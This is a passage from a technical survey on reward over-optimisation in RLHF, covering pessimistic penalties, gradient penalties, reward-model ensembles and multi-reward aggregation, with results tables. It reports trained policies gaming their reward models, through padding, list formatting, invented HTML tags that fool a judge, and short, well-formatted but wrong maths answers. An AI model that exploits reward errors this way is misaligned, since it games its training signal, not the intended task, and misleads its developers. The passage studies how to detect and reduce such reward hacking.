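T is the reward model's hidden state and P is the prediction. In a simplified linear setting, this provably beats best-of-N by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(log N). The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with up to 512 samples.

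| Test | Score only, peak | Score only, 512 samples | Both, peak | Both, 512 samples | Penalty only, 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the penalty raised the peak and prevented most of the later fall, so pessimism didn't reduce the gains there. But on the other two tests, the most familiar-looking answers were better than those chosen using the reward model at all. A reward model that poor can identify few real improvements, so these two tests can't show whether pessimism would miss them.

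The results of Huang, Block and colleagues are more informative, because some of their reward models were good. With the two reward models that were strongest on school mathematics, the chi-squared rule raised accuracy by 12.0 and 12.4 percent, compared with 12.1 and 13.1 for best-of-N. The rule therefore sacrificed little accuracy, if any, at a well-chosen β. The 8-point loss from the KL penalty with an answer-checking program shows that the loss can be much larger when the reward needs little protection from over-optimisation.

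### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues restrict something other than distance. They suspect that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy's weights makes the reward drop. Their objective therefore penalises the squared length of the gradient of the expected proxy reward J:

$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

To apply the penalty, the software computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. It then divides the difference between the two gradients by the size of the move to get the correction. In one setup this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by about 1 percent.

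The theory assumes that similar answers have similar gold rewards. A large gap in proxy reward between two similar answers must then be an error, and policies on flatter peaks produce fewer such pairs. The proof also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. It does not rule out errors on broad, flat peaks, and a reward model that rewards padding in almost any form might have such a peak.

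| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| General instructions, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| School mathematics, checked by a program, 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| School mathematics, language model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The first two rows are win rates and the last two are accuracy, all in percent. The team tuned each penalty separately, and the gradient penalty did best in every row. In similar runs with a smaller policy and no penalty, the policy's outputs got undeserved credit from the judge for extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The win rates are weaker evidence because GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training preferences and also judged the final outputs. All the policies were also small.

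Ackermann and colleagues found a related benefit from periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy. In theory, k full rounds with a penalty of β have the same solution as one round with a penalty of β/k. In practice, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate on summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, and no fixed penalty matched that, so the result evidently depends on the path of training as well as its theoretical solution.

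### What the reference policy must already cover

None of these methods can reliably find good answers that the reference policy practically never gives. They differ in what else they require.

| Method | What it assumes about coverage |
|---|---|
| KL penalty, soft best-of-N | Good answers have enough reference probability for their reward to outweigh their rarity |
| Worst plausible weights | The comparisons cover the features of good answers |
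| Chi-squared penalty | Proxy and gold reward correlate on the reference policy's answers, and good answers are not far rarer than others |
| Chi-squared selection | The average probability ratio C is small |
| Best-of-N | For its best guarantee, even the largest probability ratio is small |
| Prediction-error penalty | Good answers resemble the policy's ordinary ones |
| Gradient penalty | No formal condition, but training must still sample good answers to learn from them |

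When every correct answer counts equally, the average and largest ratios for the ideal policy are the same. Huang, Block and colleagues suspect this is why best-of-N did so well in their tests.

### Setting the penalty

The first step is to fix the scale of the scores, because the KL solution depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving β. GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but leaves the KL term alone, so relative to the original scores, the same β restrains the policy less on prompts where the scores are close together.

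A developer can use soft best-of-N to estimate the gold reward at any β without training anything. The developer samples 64 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, has an independent judge rate them, with people checking a portion, and then reweights the answers for each β. If the scores span 4 points and the developer accepts a KL error of 0.1, the formula in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* implies that 64 samples are enough for β down to 4 / log(1 + 4 × 64 × 0.1), or about 1.2. Smaller values need more samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a similar tuning method, HedgeTune, which also uses known gold rewards.

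A developer can use the same ratings to calculate the correlation ρ, which determines a starting weight for a chi-squared penalty. When ρ = 0.8, the starting weight is 0.6 times the standard deviation of the proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried much smaller weights, so the developer should then try smaller values.

The preview misses exploits that are too rare to appear in the sample, so the next step is a few short training runs with the β that looked best, with one or two larger values, and with no penalty. At regular checkpoints, the developer measures the KL divergence and has the independent judge rate fresh answers. If runs with and without the penalty reach the same quality at the same divergence, the penalty is only slowing the policy's drift, and early stopping will work as well. If the penalised runs are better, the penalty is worth keeping. When two values of β do about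 equally well, the larger is safer, because in the two-answer example halving β from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the overrated answer's share from 13 to 96 percent.

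## Combining several reward models in an ensemble

The prediction-error penalty in the previous section uses a single reward model's hidden states to estimate whether its score is likely to be wrong. A developer can also have several reward models score the same answer. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one model's mistake will get ordinary scores from the others.

### Three rules for combining scores

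Suppose k reward models give an answer the scores r₁ to r_k. Developers mostly combine them by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple λ of the variance from the mean:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The table applies these rules to two answers, each scored by the same five models.

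| | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 4.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.10 | B |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 | A |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 0.04 | A |

Four of the five models score A higher, but the fifth gives B a 4.0, which puts B ahead on the mean. Averaging only divides that model's error by five, so a policy that raises one model's score by 10 still gains 2 points. Taking the minimum or penalising variance removes most of that gain.

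The minimum and the variance penalty also reject some good answers. If four models score an answer 3.0 and the fifth scores it -1.0, the mean is 2.2, the minimum is -1.0 and the penalised score is 0.92. Both conservative rules rank this answer below A. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, and the variance penalty is as large for one unusually low score as for one unusually high score. The variance penalty is sensitive to scale. Doubling all the scores doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same balance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem.

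None of the rules for combining scores helps when all the models make the same mistake. If all five overrate a padded answer and score it 4.0, its combined score is 4.0 under every rule.

### The 2023 experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three rules in a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labelled pairs of answers. The team trained five proxies on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set each scoring head's initial weights and the order of the data. They also made a noisy copy of the data by flipping 25 percent of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

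In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples and 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, the ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single proxy by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but those that used the mean score did over-optimise when the labels were noisy.

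In PPO, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with hardly any loss of gold reward. With a single reward model trained on noisy labels, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, which held the policy back considerably.

Coste and colleagues also recorded how much the five models' scores differed during PPO with noisy labels. The variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but by only about 20 percent with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had evidently moved the policy towards answers that only some of the models scored highly. Ensembles of four models worked about as well as ensembles of five, and both were noticeably better than ensembles of three.

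Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, with a different random seed for each copy. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with the source.

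The 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on the summary and assistant tasks, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often, including on answers that the other models scored much lower. An ensemble of models with the same pretraining can therefore make its scores look more certain than they are.

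With the largest reward models, best-of-N summaries beat the starting policy's in 85.3 percent of comparisons when a single model picked them. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3 percent when the models had different fine-tuning seeds and 90 percent when they had different pretraining seeds. A larger T5 reward model judged the comparisons, but it had learned from the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

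During reinforcement learning, several habits spread even with the more diverse ensembles:

| Task | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent, from about 8 percent in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled, and so did the amount of text copied from the post |
| News summaries | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers |

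Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, even though annotators had shown no clear preference for lists, which were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble can disagree about close comparisons and still give similar, mistaken scores to text far from their training data, because they all extrapolate in the same way.

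### Why the conclusions differ

The main difference is probably what counted as an error. In the simulation, one gold model both labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers. If that model scored lists too highly, a proxy that learned to do the same was counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues trained most of their reward models on human preferences and then examined the policies' text, so they could spot biases that the reward models shared.

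The errors may also have differed in kind. Flipping labels at random adds no consistent pattern to the data, so the resulting mistakes may vary between training runs, whereas a misleading pattern in human preferences can lead every run to make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence, which gave it more opportunity to find errors that the reward models shared.

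The simulation's five proxy reward models all started from the same pretrained model, so greater diversity can't explain its better results. The papers' findings also differ less than their conclusions suggest, because the simulation, too, needed a KL penalty to stop over-optimisation in PPO.

The studies disagree more about which rule to use for combining the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences, with the mean usually at or near the top and the minimum generally worse. But they drew at most 64 samples per prompt in best-of-N, compared with 12,500 in the simulation. The minimum helps when one model badly overrates an answer, and a much larger search is more likely to find such an answer.

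### How shared errors limit an ensemble

Suppose each model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. Adding up the variances and covariances gives the variance of the mean's error:

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The effective size k_eff is the number of models with independent errors that would reduce the variance by the same amount.

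| Models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models is equivalent to only two independent ones. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) measured an effective size of about 1.5 for panels of four reward models. This implies a correlation of 0.56, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the effective size above 1.8. The true effective size may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like a mistake shared by the whole panel.

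The same variance limits the damage from best-of-N. If the errors have light tails, the winning answer's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\text{Var}(\bar e)\,\log N}$$

leaving out any constant that affects all answers to a prompt equally. With σ = 1 and 32 candidates, the limit is 2.63 for a single model. Five models lower it to 1.18 if their errors are independent, but only to 2.04 if the correlation is 0.5.

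Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal errors they share. Suppose each of k models has an error made up of a shared part c and an independent part u. The error of their mean score has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/k, but their disagreement depends only on u. The scores can't separate quality from shared error either, because they would be the same if an answer were one point worse and every model overrated it by one point more. To detect a shared error, the developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human judgements or a program that checks answers.

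*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for policies trained with a KL penalty. It treats the reward models as independent draws from one training process, such as runs with different seeds, and averages their scores. As the number of models n grows, the gap in gold reward between the resulting policy and one trained on the process's expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the expected reward equals the gold reward, a large enough ensemble therefore removes reward hacking. If the process gives every model the same bias, the policy converges on the best answers according to the biased reward.

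The proof first limits how much a change of reward can matter. If two policies train on rewards r and s with a KL penalty of weight β, their gold rewards differ by at most

$$C_\beta \cdot \text{std}(r^*) \cdot \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(r-s)^2\big]}$$

where r* is the gold reward. Taking r as the ensemble's mean and s as the expected reward, the square root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for any average of independent draws.

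However, the constant C_β can be very large. For rewards between -1 and 1, the proof shows only that it is at most e^(2/β)/β, which is 7.4 for β = 1 and about 5 billion for β = 0.1. With a weak KL penalty, the theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee for an ensemble of practical size. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that an ensemble was over-optimised even though its judges came from different model families, which should share fewer errors. The reward for a solution to a school mathematics problem was the average log-probability of "Yes" from four judges based on Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

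Averaging logarithms is already fairly conservative. If three judges give a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the combined probability is 0.29, whereas the ordinary mean is 0.68. But the Qwen judge was the policy itself, so training could also have made it more willing to approve its own answers. Four fixed judges would have been a fairer test.

Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining scores, using five reward models to pick from 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The mean picked a correct answer 10.0 percent of the time. The minimum and a penalty on disagreement both reached 10.8 percent, and the best single model reached 7.5 percent. These differences are within the margin of error. Compared with the average of the five single models, the ensemble raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Picking a correct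 answer whenever there was one would have given 36.7 percent, so most of the reward models' errors remained. However, the policy that generated the answers was very weak and solved only about 3 percent of problems per attempt.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared three designs with three members each, based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model:

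| Design | What each member has of its own | Approximate total size |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | The whole network | 21 billion |
| Several heads | A linear scoring head of about 4,100 weights | 7 billion |
| LoRA members | A scoring head and a small set of LoRA matrices | Slightly over 7 billion |

In best-of-N, the separate models and the LoRA members did best. Three separate models didn't fit in memory during PPO. The policy trained with LoRA members scored 4.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.20 for several heads, but each score has a margin of about 0.1, so this is weak evidence that LoRA members are better. The LoRA members worked only after the team had fine-tuned the shared network on part of the preference data. The mean and a rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation did about equally well.

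Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, got good results with heads alone. They put three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter network and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward in PPO. The resulting policy's gold reward was similar to that of a policy trained with three separate reward models. The shared network needed only one pass over the training data, while each separate model needed three. However, the separate models all started from the same pretrained model, so this comparison shows only that heads can match one of the less diverse kinds of ensemble.

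Members that share most of their weights may disagree too little for their disagreement to be useful. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary LoRA members gave poor estimates of uncertainty. To make the members differ more, they stacked one of the two thin matrices from each member into a single matrix and trained the members to increase its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) relative to its overall size. If each member's matrix has perpendicular rows of equal length, five mutually perpendicular members score √5 (about 2.2) times as high as five identical ones.

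Zhai and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of the members' standard deviation from the reward, and report that this reduced over-optimisation. But the diversity term acts on the members' weights, and members with different weights can still make the same mistakes. A developer should therefore check whether the members disagree more on answers that people judge the ensemble to have overrated.

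An ensemble's members can also be merged into one network. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) make eight copies, called experts, of a language model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. During training, one expert is always active and a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. They then average the experts' weights to get a single ordinary layer, with the always-active expert counting for 75 percent of the average. Averaging weights isn't the same as averaging scores, because the network isn't linear, but the merged model is as fast as a single one.

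| Reward model, 1.1 billion parameters | Training time | Time per batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Four separate models | 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Experts before merging | 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Merged experts | 2 hours | 382 ms |

With six routed experts active during training, the policy trained on the merged model won 36.4 percent of comparisons with the single-model policy, lost 21.3 percent and tied the rest. It won 22.0 percent and lost 17.6 percent against a policy trained on the mean score of four separate models, and won 28.3 percent and lost 11.5 percent against one trained on their minimum score. With four active experts, it lost slightly more often than it won against the mean-score policy. Merging also achieved higher gold reward than WARM, an earlier method that averages the weights of separately trained reward models.

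These were weak reward models, though. On tests of human preferences, the merged version was right only 58 to 61 percent of the time, and the single model fell below chance on one test. The gold reward still declined after its peak with the merged version, but much less than with the single model.

All of these designs save computation, but they build an ensemble's members from one pretrained network, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to limit diversity. The members probably share more errors than reward models built on separately pretrained networks.

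### Putting the scores on a common scale

Adding a constant to the scores of all candidates for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so this constant can differ between reward models. It doesn't affect how the candidates rank by their mean score across the models, but it can completely change how they rank by their minimum score.

Suppose the model that scored B at 4.0 subtracts 10 from all its scores for that prompt. It now scores A at -9 and B at -6, with the same gap as before. These are the lowest scores for both answers, so the minimum depends on this model alone and ranks B first. The variance penalty now also favours B, because subtracting 10 makes the models seem to disagree more about A. The median can go wrong too, since the constants partly determine which model's score falls in the middle.

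Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants during training by adding a small penalty to the loss:

$$\eta\,\big(r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}}\big)^2$$

Scores of 5 and 4 have the same Bradley-Terry loss as scores of 0.5 and -0.5, but the penalty applies only to the first pair. All the models therefore learn to centre their scores near zero for every prompt.

For models without this training, correcting the scores by subtracting each model's average for the current group can defeat the purpose of the conservative rules. Suppose the group contains only A and B. After the subtraction, the model that overrates B gives A -1.5 and B 1.5, while the other four give A between 0.20 and 0.45 and B between -0.45 and -0.20. The minimum is then -1.5 for A and -0.45 for B, so the overrated answer wins. The variance is the same for both answers, so it doesn't affect their order.

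A safer baseline is each model's average score on separate answers from the reference policy, similar to the correction that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used to compare scores across prompts. With this baseline, an unusually high score for B doesn't lower A's. The models' scores should also have a similar spread, because a model whose scores vary twice as much has twice the influence on the mean. Afrin and Shihab standardise each model's scores on separate data for this reason, but they note that one overall correction doesn't remove constants that differ between prompts.

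Combining multi-response scorers takes more care, because the constant each one adds to its scores can also depend on the other candidates and their order. The mean still works if each scorer processes the whole group in one sequence, since each pass then adds the same constant to every candidate's score. Each scorer can process the candidates in a different order, which averages out some position bias without extra passes. However, differences between the scorers' outputs would then partly reflect the order, so they would be a poor basis for a variance penalty.

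To use the minimum or the variance penalty, a developer could put the same few reference answers at the start of every sequence and subtract each scorer's average score for them from its scores for the candidates. Under a causal mask, the candidates that follow can't change the reference answers' scores. This proposal follows from how the scorers work and still needs an experimental test. Trying it with several heads would take little compute, since five small scoring heads like the one Yang, Ma and colleagues used could share one network and score the whole group in a single pass.

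### Adding rewards for different qualities

Developers also add up rewards for different qualities, such as correctness, format and length, but this sum has a different purpose from an ensemble's mean. The members of an ensemble all estimate the same quality, so if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Scores for different qualities can correctly differ, since a correct answer in the wrong format should score high for correctness and low for format.

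In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) show that a policy can exploit a sum of rewards even when each reward is valid. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, using equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the reward for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, properly formatted but wrong answers, which earn two of the three available points.

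GRPO can discourage correct answers in this situation. Suppose three of four candidates are wrong but short and well formatted, so they score 2 each. The fourth is correct but misses the format and length requirements, so it scores 1. Its advantage is -1.73, and each wrong answer's is 0.58. As training makes correct answers rarer, fewer groups contain a correct answer that could receive a high reward.

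Yuan and colleagues adjust the weights during training, raising them for rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. The table shows the scores for each quality, averaged over three mathematics tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Weights | Correctness | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal and fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed, with double weight on correctness | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
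| Adjusted during training | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Doubling the weight on correctness wasn't enough. With weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, a wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements still scores the same as a correct answer that meets neither. The adjusted weights raised correctness above its starting level, but gave lower format and length scores than fixed weights did. A simpler option is to award points for format and length only when the answer is correct, though a group of only wrong answers then provides no signal.

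The problem is milder when the rewards tend to rise together. In chat training with learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, adjusting the reward weights raised the average score for the same policy model only from 78.9 to 79.5. These test scores came from the reward model used in training, so they can't be used to tell whether the policy exploited that model's errors.
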